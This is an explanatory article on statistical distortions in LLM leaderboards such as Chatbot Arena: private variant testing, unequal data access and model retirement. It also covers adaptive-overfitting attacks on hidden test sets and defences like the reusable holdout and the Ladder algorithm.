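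The gap suggests an s_v of about 24 points, close to the 26 used in the simulation. But a single pair is very weak evidence about the spread of a whole family, and Meta's 27 variants may have been much more or less alike. The experiment confirms that the order of models with similar Arena scores depended partly on luck.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. It argues that the variance in the original simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to Arena. The revised simulation addresses the complaint about method by generating votes and fitting the Bradley-Terry model. But its results still depend on a chosen spread for the variants' true levels, so Arena's objection to the size of the gain still holds.

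LMArena also says that the two identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores gave no sign of different performance. This is correct, as expected for identical models. But overlap is generally a poor test of whether two models differ. The intervals of the 32B pair also overlap, despite fairly good evidence of a real difference. And if readers look only at the order, overlap doesn't help a developer whose model got the lower score by chance.

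Arena measured the effect of luck alone by simulating identical submissions, starting from real votes, and found that the best of 50 would gain about 11 points if each had 3,000 votes. The formula gives 2.25 × 6.3, or about 14 points. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 in their appendix because they use √(2 ln N) instead of the exact value. The two sides therefore do not disagree much about luck, which adds between 11 and 18 points, and probably about 14, for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. It adds less if the variants differ.

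Luck raises the best score much more when samples are smaller. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled a set of 4,676 Arena matches under different scoring set-ups. Picking the best of 27 raised the score by 56, 45 or 32 points, depending on the set-up. By comparison, the formula implies that luck adds less than 13 points to the best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. A specialised leaderboard with few votes is therefore easier to top by luck than the main one.

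LMArena also argues that its private testing is fair. Its policy on testing unreleased models, it says, has been public since March 2024, and any developer may submit as many variants as it likes, subject to capacity. It says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew how much private testing was possible. In its reply, LMArena does not dispute their count of 27 variants from Meta. Even if every developer had the same permission, each one's gain in score depends on how many variants it tested.

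In its first response on social media, Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, never the highest score from testing. Willison found this response disappointing. As the formula shows, the defence is weak because a developer who uses private scores to decide which model to release will usually release the one that scored highest.

### How fast fresh votes remove the luck

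Arena's strongest statistical argument is that voting continues after release, so new votes move the winner's score towards its true level. *Feedback on Figure 7* calls the bias "asymptotically zero", meaning that it approaches zero as new votes accumulate.

How quickly this happens depends on what the organiser does with the old votes. If it keeps them, the published score is roughly an average of the old and new results, and the remaining luck is

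original luck × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

When 50 identical variants each receive 3,000 private votes, luck raises the best score by 14 points. After 2,000 fresh votes, 8.5 points of that gain remain. After 3,000, 7 points remain, or 5.5 if Arena's figure of 11 points for the initial gain is right. Reducing the gain to less than one point takes about 40,000 fresh votes.

In its reply, LMArena says it used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing", which implies that private votes counted towards the score at launch. Votes cast after release, which correct the score, came in more slowly than the private ones. Under the policy of May 2025, LMArena gave a model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and after release the weight fell to 1, or 3 for a model in the top ten. Meanwhile, the developer benefited from the inflated score during the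 launch, when customers and journalists are most attentive.

If the organiser discards the private votes and starts again, the upward bias disappears immediately. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) defend private testing on this basis, arguing that developers can then use it to learn which of their models is better without gaining anything from the noise. The margin of error is wider at first. A score based on 1,000 fresh votes has a standard error of 11 points, compared with 5.5 for a score that also includes 3,000 private votes. But the fresh score is equally likely to be too high or too low, while the combined score starts out too high for whichever developer tested most.

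Neither approach affects the real part of the rise. In the example with 20 variants and an s_v of 10, the score would fall from 1222 towards 1216 and stay there.

### What a few points do to a ranking

A model with a 14-point advantage would win only 52% of votes against an otherwise equal rival, so Arena understandably calls the effect minimal. The advantage matters more for rank, since only 18 points separated first place from twelfth on Arena's overall list in September 2026.

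Hays and colleagues used simulations based on Arena's leaderboards as of 1 January 2026 to estimate the effect on rank. They treated the published scores as the models' true levels, added between one and five exact copies of a model, and generated new votes. They then compared the rank of the highest copy with the rank the model got on its own. Some models moved up seven or more places with one extra copy. Each additional copy raised the rank further, but by a little less than the one before. The gains were largest on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes for each pair of models, such as those for coding and expert questions, and for models whose scores were close to those of several rivals.

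These results show the effect luck can have when variants do not really differ. The assumptions favour Arena, since the simulated voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Some models gained seven places, but that is not the average gain. The copies were also all public, so the study does not directly measure private testing.

Hays and colleagues use a simple example to show how much luck can affect who ranks first. If ten developers have equally good models and each submits one, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one developer submits 20 copies and the others submit one each, that developer has 20 of the 29 entries and a 69% chance of first place. The chance is the same if the developer tests its copies privately, as long as the organiser publishes its best copy's private score unchanged.

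Hays and colleagues note that, as of March 2026, Arena did not allow ties in its rankings. Two models with overlapping intervals therefore received different ranks.

### Whether the real part means a better model

In its reply, LMArena says that any substantial boost has to come from improvements to the model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. *Feedback on Figure 7* says the simulation confuses luck with real differences between variants, since choosing between variants with different true levels is "part of a benchmark's job".

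This argument is statistically correct. If a developer releases a variant whose true level on Arena is 16 points above the average of its siblings, Arena's users do prefer it, and the score does not overstate how much. A developer whose models are better on average may still end up with a worse model on the leaderboard if it tests only one variant. Singh and colleagues simulated such a case and called the result a distortion. But the leaderboard still ranks the two released models correctly for anyone who wants the same things as Arena's voters.

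The remaining disagreement is over that condition. Willison suspected that voters favour features such as bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, which may have little to do with how good a model is. Willison's own favourite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked only 20th on Arena at the time, though one person's preference is weak evidence. Arena's team took the opposite view in comments quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

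The formula can accommodate both views by splitting the real difference d into general quality and fit to Arena's voters. Suppose that, among the variants, quality has a standard deviation of 6 points and fit to the voters has a standard deviation of 8, and that the two vary independently. Together they give the same s_v of 10 as before, since 6² + 8² = 10². Each part contributes to the expected rise in proportion to its variance. Of the 22 points gained from 20 variants, about 6 would be better quality, 10 would be a closer fit to the voters' taste, and 6 would be luck. Swapping the two standard deviations would swap the quality and fit figures. Nobody could distinguish these cases by collecting more votes on Arena, however many.

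Cohere's internal tests found little overall difference between two versions of Aya Vision 32B, but Arena users' votes separated them by 38 points. If most of that gap was real, the voters may have noticed a difference in quality that Cohere's tests did not detect, or they may have preferred one version's style.

Singh and colleagues argued in a summary on Cohere's website, published with the paper in April 2025, that hidden testing makes it hard to distinguish real progress from strategic optimisation. They did not withdraw their findings on private testing after Arena's reply. Slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues for that year's NeurIPS machine learning conference still list private testing as the first finding and include the experiment with the Aya Vision models. The slides give no estimate of how much of the real gain is general quality, and neither does Arena.

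Measuring how much of the real gain is quality would require scores for the rejected variants as well as the winner, both from Arena and from tests that don't depend on its voters' taste. If the variants that did best on Arena also tended to do best on the other tests, most of the real gain would be quality. Willison asked Arena to publish part of this information by listing, next to each leading model, how many variants the developer had tested and what all of them had scored. Only Arena and Meta have the private scores for the 27 Meta variants, so nobody else can do the calculation for them.

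## What heavier access to an evaluation gives a developer

A private test on Arena gives a developer data as well as a score. The developer can collect the prompts visitors type while judging one of its variants, and it may later receive some of their votes. Prompts show what visitors ask for, and votes show which answers they like. A developer can use both to build its next model, so heavy testing can keep helping it even after new votes have removed the effect of luck from its score.

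### Prompts, votes and what to log

Arena must send each prompt to the servers that run the model, so a developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the model answers. It could see the questions in a benchmark's hidden test set the same way. On Arena, it doesn't see the rival model's answer or the vote, but in early 2025 it could request them for a sample of up to 20% of the data on its own models. A developer whose model ran on another company's servers often had only this sample and Arena's public data.

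Singh and colleagues had 567,319 prompts from Cohere's records of running its own models for about six months. Arena's samples for a whole year gave them only 43,729 battles, as Arena calls comparisons between two models.

The gain in score from extra variants levels off quickly, but prompts keep accumulating. For each model, the number is roughly

prompts received = battles per day × share of battles × days in use

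and the developer's total is the sum over all its models. On a site with 10,000 battles a day, a developer with one model in 3% of battles for 30 days receives 9,000 prompts. A developer with ten variants, each in 5% of battles, receives 150,000. Singh and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale when Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

An organiser that wants to know who benefits should log these quantities for each developer:

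| Quantity | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Tests | Every variant, released or not, with its start and end dates |
| Prompts received | Prompts sent to the developer's servers, plus any conversations and votes the organiser shares |
| Share of traffic | Each model's share of battles, day by day |
| Time listed | Days on which visitors could still meet the model, which may end long before its name leaves the leaderboard |

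### Who received Arena's data

In their audit, which covered January 2024 to April 2025, Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of Arena's data from the number of battles its public models had played. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose licences usually restrict their use, received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models, which have permissive licences, received 8.9%.

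LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. But the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers and differ over which models to call "open".

The data can be concentrated in a few companies even when open-weight models have a large share of it, since Meta's Llama models are open-weight. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of Stanford, Princeton, UC Berkeley and the non-profit Allen AI.

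These shares of battles are only a rough guide to what each developer learned, because a developer whose open model ran on someone else's servers may have seen few of its prompts. The estimates probably understate how much data the heaviest testers received, because they rest on public records, which omit variants that developers tested but never released.

LMArena says the imbalance in testing arises because larger labs develop more models and so submit more. This is plausible and addresses the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't change how much data each developer gets. Singh and colleagues also show that developers with more models and more battles tend to have higher top scores. This is weak evidence that data access raises scores, because rich companies can afford both better models and more of them.

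### How often visitors met each model

Arena, not the visitor, chooses which two models appear, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that it changes its sampling weights as models come and go. Singh and colleagues used their script's daily visits to estimate how often each model appeared. These were some developers' highest daily rates in early 2025, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the battle counts:

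| Developer and model | Battles with the model | Rate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | 34 of 100 | 34% | 25–44% |
| Google, "enigma" (unreleased) | 52 of 152 | 34% | 27–42% |
| xAI, "anonymous-test" (unreleased) | 22 of 100 | 22% | 15–31% |
| Meta, "gaia" (unreleased) | 27 of 151 | 18% | 13–25% |
| Reka, "margherita-plain" (unreleased) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% | 1–8% |

Comparing each developer's highest day exaggerates the contrast, because Google had about 25 models on the site and Reka had one, which gave Google many more chances of an unusually high count. But chance can't explain the gap between 3% and 34%. Of the 152 battles the script recorded on Google's highest day, "enigma" appeared in 52 and a second unreleased Google model appeared in 36. Each battle has two answers, so the two models wrote 88 of the 304 answers recorded that day, or 29%.

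LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. The rates within a single company partly support this. Anthropic's older Claude 3 Opus never exceeded 1.7%, while its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 16.2%.

LMArena's written sampling weights are highest for new models and allow at most a fivefold difference in how often two models appear on the same day. On 19 March 2025, Meta's "gaia" appeared in 27 battles and Allen AI's OLMo 2 in 5, which fits those weights if OLMo 2 had already collected its 3,000 votes. The tenfold gap between Google and Reka is harder to explain because both models were new. But the two counts come from different days, and a new model gets a smaller share when many others are also new.

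Arena's founders had proposed a different rule in 2024, and Singh and colleagues want Arena to use it. It favours pairs of models for which one more vote would do most to reduce uncertainty. The chance of choosing a pair that already has n votes is proportional to

σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

where σ measures how much the votes on that pair vary. With equal σ, a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up as a pair with 1,000. This would make the scores more accurate for a given number of votes. It would not equalise access to data, because new models would still get the most battles and a developer with many variants always has new models.

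### When models stop getting votes

A model also stops generating data when Arena stops showing it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles in the records for 3 March to 23 April 2025, while Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. They describe all 205 as silently retired, but their breakdown by licence implies that about 38 of these were on Arena's list, which leaves about 167 that were not.

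Open models were only slightly more likely to disappear, at about 88% compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The difference in disclosure was larger, with roughly 87% of open models fading out without appearing on the official list, compared with half of proprietary models. This could have happened without Arena deciding to drop any of them, because visitors cast a limited number of votes each day, and votes for new models and private variants leave fewer for old ones.

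Retiring a model can also change how the remaining models rank. Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, competing on two kinds of task. Most of the first 1,000 battles used Task 1 and most of the next 1,000 used Task 2. In one version all four models stayed throughout, and in the other D left halfway.

The result follows from the chosen win rates. On Task 2, D beats B in 80% of battles and C in 90%, but loses to A in 80%. So if D leaves before the second half, B and C avoid many losses and A misses many wins. The table shows what the win rates imply if each half uses only one task, all available pairs meet equally often, and a tie counts as half a win.

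| Model | Task 1 win rate | Task 2 win rate, D present | Task 2 win rate, D gone | Rank if D stays | Rank if D leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 48% | 67% | 60% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 72% | 40% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 53% | 30% | 40% | 4 | 3 |
| D | 27% | 63% | – | 3 | 4 |

D drops to last place because its score now depends entirely on the task it is bad at. Arena's reweighting can't fix this because it can only make existing votes count for more, and D received no votes on Task 2.

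The simulation proves that such reversals are possible but doesn't show that they are common. Real models rarely swap strengths as sharply as D does. But Arena's mix of prompts did change a great deal. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

The mix changed again on 12 May 2026, when Arena's scores began to include votes from ordinary one-model chats that Arena converts into battles, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve code. Models that Arena retired before it began experimenting with these chats in March have no votes on them.

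Retiring many models could also break the chain of comparisons that the Bradley-Terry model depends on. In a second simulation, with seven models, Singh and colleagues restricted which pairs could meet, and the lower four came out in the wrong order. They don't show that the chain ever broke in Arena's own records. An organiser can guard against both problems by keeping a few older models in regular battles as fixed points of comparison.

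### What old prompts are worth

Arena gets new prompts every day, so a developer can't just memorise the test, but some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including near-copies. Removing duplicates shrank each month's collection by about a fifth on average.

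Exact repeats of prompts could raise a model's score by roughly 25 Arena points at most. This assumes that 7.3% of next month's battles use prompts the developer has already seen, and that its model wins all of those battles instead of half. Its overall win rate against an equally strong rival would then rise from 50% to 53.7%. A gain that large would have lifted the twelfth-placed model to first in September 2026. The real gain must be much smaller, because no model wins every time and LMArena thins out the most frequent prompts, which are the easiest to prepare for.

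Old prompts are probably more useful for predicting what visitors will ask next. Arena's visitors are an unusual group. Singh and colleagues cite a released set of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions concern Star Trek and none mentions Chaucer. A developer that knows these habits can adjust its training data to match them, even without training on Arena prompts.

To estimate the benefit of Arena data, Singh and colleagues post-trained three versions of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. Each was trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, but the share of examples from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

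They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

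The "112% gain" that Singh and colleagues report is the relative rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the jump in win rate from 0% to 30% Arena data is far too large to be luck. The further rise at 70% is less certain. MMLU scores fell slightly and then mostly recovered, so Arena data neither improved them nor steadily lowered them. MMLU is a limited check because it tests factual knowledge, and better writing or clearer explanations would hardly change the scores.

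LMArena rejects the 112% figure as a claim about Arena because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI model, GPT-4o, with no human votes. This objection is largely right. If Arena's visitors had voted as GPT-4o did, the tested model would have gained about 200 points, and Singh and colleagues report no Arena votes that show a gain close to that.

Singh and colleagues defend ArenaHard by pointing out that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across existing models might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, which is the usual worry under Goodhart's law. The NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper kept the reported gain and described it as a gain on ArenaHard.

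The experiment still shows that Arena data can greatly improve answers to Arena's kind of prompt, as rated by an AI judge. It can't show whether the model learned more from the prompts or from the answers that came with them. Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because they didn't try to find the best mixture and large developers may have five to ten times as much Arena data. They have no direct evidence of what those developers did with it.

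Results on Arena provide some evidence that tuning a model for the site's visitors raises its score. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that its high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a version optimised for the leaderboard, and the ordinary version did much worse there. This doesn't show how much of the advantage came from Arena data.

By 2026 Arena had shown how well large numbers of votes can predict further votes. Its AutoEval system replaces human voters with a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which answer people will prefer. The system has the new model answer real prompts, uses the reward model to judge the answers, and calculates an Arena score in the usual way. Arena considers the reward model accurate enough for practical use. A developer with enough votes of its own could presumably build something similar and compare hundreds of variants without entering any of them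 in Arena.

### Is the advantage unfair?

Arena's organisers defend both data access and private testing by arguing that they help models suit users' preferences. That justifies giving developers data, but it doesn't justify giving some developers far more than others.

Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, accepts part of each side's argument. Training on the test questions is clearly wrong, but training on the same kind of task can be a legitimate way to improve a model. It becomes unfair when some developers can do much more of it than others. Dominguez-Olmedo therefore wants Arena to release all its data instead of limiting how much each developer collects. Under limits, developers would keep the data they had already collected, and rich companies could still buy preference data elsewhere.

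Full release of Arena's data would let all developers fit their models to its visitors about equally well. Much of the distortion that now favors some developers would then be shared, and the ranking would depend more on other qualities. The proposal assumes that extra data is worth little to a developer that already has all of Arena's. This is plausible, but Dominguez-Olmedo doesn't test it. Full release would also make every score a less reliable guide for buyers whose needs differ from those of Arena's visitors. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this, and thinks more pressure on the benchmark would make people ask how much they should care who leads it.

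### Data sharing in 2026

Arena's written policy, as of April 2026, treats models more evenly than before. Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, with a higher chance for new and leading ones. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models, so unreleased models can appear in at most 80%. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as it promised after the audit.

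Arena's commitments on data have become vaguer. In May 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, offered developers of unreleased models samples of up to 20% of the votes. The 2026 policy allows it to share conversation data with these developers "to help them improve their models" but gives no percentage. According to its *FAQ*, Arena may share visitors' conversations in private evaluations with developers after removing anything that identifies the visitors. From July 2025 it also promised to publicly release all the votes behind the leaderboard, though not all the prompts. The 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction of the data".

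Developers can also pay for feedback data. When LMArena launched its commercial evaluations in 2025, it included "representative samples of feedback data" in the service. Constantin reports that customers pay according to how much they use. A richer developer may therefore be able to buy more feedback. LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method and to offer flexible prices to non-profits and developers of open-weight models, but neither promise limits how much feedback a customer can buy.

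Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. It had about 3 million at the time of the audit in early 2025. One percent of the newer total is 820,000 votes, more than a quarter of the earlier total.

Neither the policy nor the changelog gives each developer's share of prompts or votes. An outsider could count battles in the data Arena publishes, much as Singh and colleagues did, but that count would not include any feedback Arena had shared or sold privately.

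## Choosing how much feedback each submission receives

Arena gets new prompts every day, but many benchmarks score every model on the same hidden questions. Even when the questions are hidden, each score gives the developer a little information about the answer key. The organiser can limit this by giving less feedback on each submission. The options range from a full breakdown by task to no results until the end of the year.

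### Learning the answers from scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the organiser set the answer key by tossing coins. Nobody can predict the answers, so every honest method should score about 50%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how to beat such a test with what they call a boosting attack. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, uses a slightly stronger version:

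1. Fill in 100 answer sheets at random and submit each one.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50%. Invert the ones below 50%, changing every yes to no and every no to yes, so that a 48% sheet becomes a 52% sheet.
3. Make a final sheet by giving each question the answer that most of the 100 sheets now give.

The final sheet scores about 60%. Random sheets average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and inverting those that score below 50% raises the average to about 51.3%. The majority vote combines this small advantage across 100 sheets. On 1,000 fresh coin tosses, the same method scores about 50%, because the earlier scores contained no information about those tosses.

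With k sheets and n questions, the final score is roughly Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations. The table compares this score with the score from picking the best random sheet, which is the winner's curse calculated earlier.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% |
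| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% |

Zheng's simulation on 1,000 labels also reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions. Selecting the best single sheet improves the result very slowly because the scores are used only to choose among existing sheets. Adaptive reuse, such as the majority vote, can do much more damage because it uses the scores to build a new sheet.

Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 questions. Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to prevent the attack.

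A developer might try many small changes, keep those that raised the score and combine them in the next model. Some of the changes will have helped only on the benchmark's particular questions. When they are combined, these lucky gains add up much as they would with random answers, even if the developer has no wish to cheat.

### How many questions a test needs

If a developer fixes all k submissions before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one score misses its true level by more than ε is at most

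2k × e^(−2ε²n)

Under this formula, keeping every score within 2 points of the truth with 95% confidence requires about 10,400 questions for 100 submissions and 16,100 for 10,000. A hundredfold increase in submissions requires only about 55% more questions because n, the number of questions, grows with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions.

The formula no longer applies once a submission depends on earlier scores. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) surveys this case. It considers queries whose answers are averages over the data, such as a model's accuracy on the test. If the organiser answers k adaptive queries with plain averages, the worst error grows with √(k/n), so n has to grow in proportion to k to keep that error constant. Splitting the test into k parts and using each part once does no better.

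Adding random noise to the answers reduces the number of questions needed for a fixed accuracy to about √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 adaptive submissions therefore takes about 100 times as many questions with plain scores, or ten times as many with noise. Theorists have proved that no method can improve on √k in general. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports a matching limit on computation: under standard cryptographic assumptions, using n questions to answer more than about n² adaptive queries takes an impractical amount of computing time.

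These worst-case results show what a determined attacker could do, but studies of ordinary benchmark reuse have found much less harm.

### Adding noise to the scores

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a "reusable holdout", a hidden test set that can safely answer many adaptive queries. The developer also has a training set from the same source. For each submission, the organiser's program does the following:

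1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the hidden set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it reports the training score. It adds a little noise to this comparison.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A developer whose model does equally well on the training and hidden sets learns only that the training score was about right. The program reveals information about the hidden set mainly when the training score is misleading. The number of queries it can answer safely grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of misleading training scores grows more slowly than n².

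The noise hides the effect of any single question. Changing the answer to one question out of 1,000 moves a score by 0.1 points. If the noise is several points, the developer sees almost the same range of reported scores whichever answer is correct, and so learns almost nothing about that question. This property is called differential privacy, and it comes from research on protecting individuals' records in databases. It still holds after any calculation the developer does with the scores, including a majority vote. The leakage from k queries grows slowly, roughly with √k.

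In the coin-toss example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each reported score would cut the attacker's final score from 60% to about 53%. The attacker would need about 1,100 random sheets instead of 100 to get back to 60%. But an honest developer's scores would also typically be 5 points off. The organiser would have to return the same noisy score whenever someone resubmits the same model, or developers could remove the noise by averaging repeated scores.

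Dwork and colleagues tested their reusable holdout method on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, with coin-toss labels and 10,000 meaningless attributes. A simulated analyst built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both sets. The classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary hidden set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The reusable holdout prevented this overfitting, and in a second experiment it still let the analyst find attributes that did predict the labels. Dwork and colleagues used a smaller threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the experiment is encouraging but lacks the formal guarantee.

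Many AI benchmarks have no public training set from the same source, but Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate of the score can replace the one from a training set. A developer could therefore submit its own predicted score, and the organiser would only confirm or correct it.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt get around the general limit by asking for less. A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, so it can say nothing about the rest. Their Ladder algorithm works like this:

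1. Choose a margin η, such as 1 point.
2. Score each new submission privately.
3. If it beats the displayed score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
4. Otherwise, display the old score again.

With a margin of 1 point, a series of submissions might go as follows:

| Submission | Private score | Displayed score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61.3 | 61 |
| 2 | 61.9 | 61 |
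| 3 | 60.2 | 61 |
| 4 | 62.6 | 63 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 63 |
| 6 | 64.4 | 64 |

The displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many models the developer submits. A short list of which submissions raised it, and to what value, describes all the feedback. Relatively few such lists are possible, so the organiser can work out the risk as if the developer had fixed every possible submission in advance.

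With a suitable margin, the displayed score is very likely to be within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best submission's true level, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. The number of submissions has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. But because of the cube root, an error of 1 point requires a million questions, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 10,000 for a test that the developer takes once. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) used a randomised version to reduce the error to about 1/n^0.4, which would lower the requirement to 100,000 questions. Zheng knew of no attack that does as much damage as the Ladder's guarantee allows, so the Ladder may work better in practice than these figures suggest.

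The boosting attack does badly against the Ladder because most random sheets get no feedback. Out of 1,000 random sheets, only about seven will beat all the earlier ones, even if any improvement counts, however small. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from luck alone, while the ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly.

η is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best question by question, and displays the new score if the lead is larger than its standard error. In the earlier example of two models on 500 tasks, the 2-point lead would just pass, since its standard error is 1.7 points.

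Zheng found a way to cheat this version. The attacker submits a sheet with half yeses and half noes, then swaps one yes with one no in each new submission. Because the sheets differ on so few questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is only about 1.4 questions. A swap that corrects both answers gains two questions, which exceeds the standard error, so the attacker learns from the leaderboard that both are now right. A fixed margin of 1 point on 1,000 questions would hide such a change.

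Blum and Hardt also replayed a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, using the automatic version of the Ladder. The contest had 200 teams, 1,785 usable submissions and 12,000 test examples, of which Kaggle used 3,600 for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle. In the top ten, it swapped sixth and eighth place in the final ranking and reordered fifth to seventh on the public leaderboard. These changes were too small to be statistically significant.

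This is good evidence that the Ladder doesn't spoil an honest ranking, but only weak evidence that it prevents overfitting in real contests, because this contest had hardly any. The teams had seen Kaggle's full scores while they worked, so the replay can't show whether they would have built equally good models with less feedback.

### One developer with many accounts

The simplest way to run the Ladder is to keep a separate best score for each team. A participant with several accounts then gets several sets of feedback. Zheng shows that with M accounts the bound on the error grows to about

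(M × log k / n)^(1/3)

Keeping the same accuracy therefore takes M times as many questions. In the extreme case, a participant opens a new account for every submission. Each account displays its first score, so the Ladder gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard.

Submitting variants under different names can have the same effect as using different accounts. If a benchmark gave each of a developer's 27 variants its own Ladder, the bound on the error would triple. An organiser should therefore run one Ladder per developer. Blum and Hardt suggest an alternative, running one Ladder for each place in the ranking, that doesn't require knowing who owns which account. A new submission takes a place only if it beats the score there by the margin.

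An attacker can still recover the answer key when a leaderboard hides scores and shows only an exact ranking. Zheng describes an attack that needs just two accounts. One submits a random answer sheet, and the other submits the same sheet with one answer changed. Their ranks show which version is right. The attacker then uses the lower-ranked account to submit the leading sheet with another answer changed, and checks whether that account moves ahead. After about one submission per question, the attacker has the whole key. Zheng concludes that a leaderboard should show competitors with nearly equal scores as tied.

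### Why several criteria weaken the protection

The Ladder relies on a shared definition of "best". But benchmarks for language models often report separate results for coding, mathematics, reasoning and other tasks, and users weigh them differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this can bring back the problem the Ladder solved.

Suppose three models arrive in this order:

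| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 50 |

On a leaderboard that weights both tasks equally, C sets no record and its developer learns nothing new. If users can choose the weights, C is the best model for anyone who cares only about mathematics, so the leaderboard has to reveal something about C. With more criteria, a submission can be the best in many more ways.

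Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the greatest possible number of models that can, one after another, each beat all the earlier ones by a fixed margin under some set of weights. This number can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, d.

They describe a phase transition in the number of questions needed for a given accuracy. For any fixed number of criteria, d, this number grows with log k, as it does for the Ladder. Once d exceeds some constant times log k, it grows with √k, the same as for answering k arbitrary adaptive queries. In between, the effect of adaptivity on this number grows exponentially with d.

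This takes few criteria because log k is small. If each extra criterion doubled the possible number of records, 15 criteria would be enough for 32,768 submissions to set one each. The real rate depends on constants that the theory doesn't determine. In one of Allouah and Duchi's simulations, 36 criteria allowed 4,096 submissions to lead in turn. With 2,000 test examples, the error in the reported best score was then more than four times as large as with a single set of weights.

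Naming only the winner for each set of weights doesn't avoid the √k penalty. A developer can narrow down a model's quality by entering it alongside a model of known quality, seeing which wins, and repeating with a different known level.

Limiting the choice of weights helps more. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, without combining criteria, the maximum number of records grows only in proportion to the number of criteria, d. With ten criteria and a 5-point margin, there could be at most 201 records. But a user who needs a model for both coding and mathematics gets no ranking for that combination.

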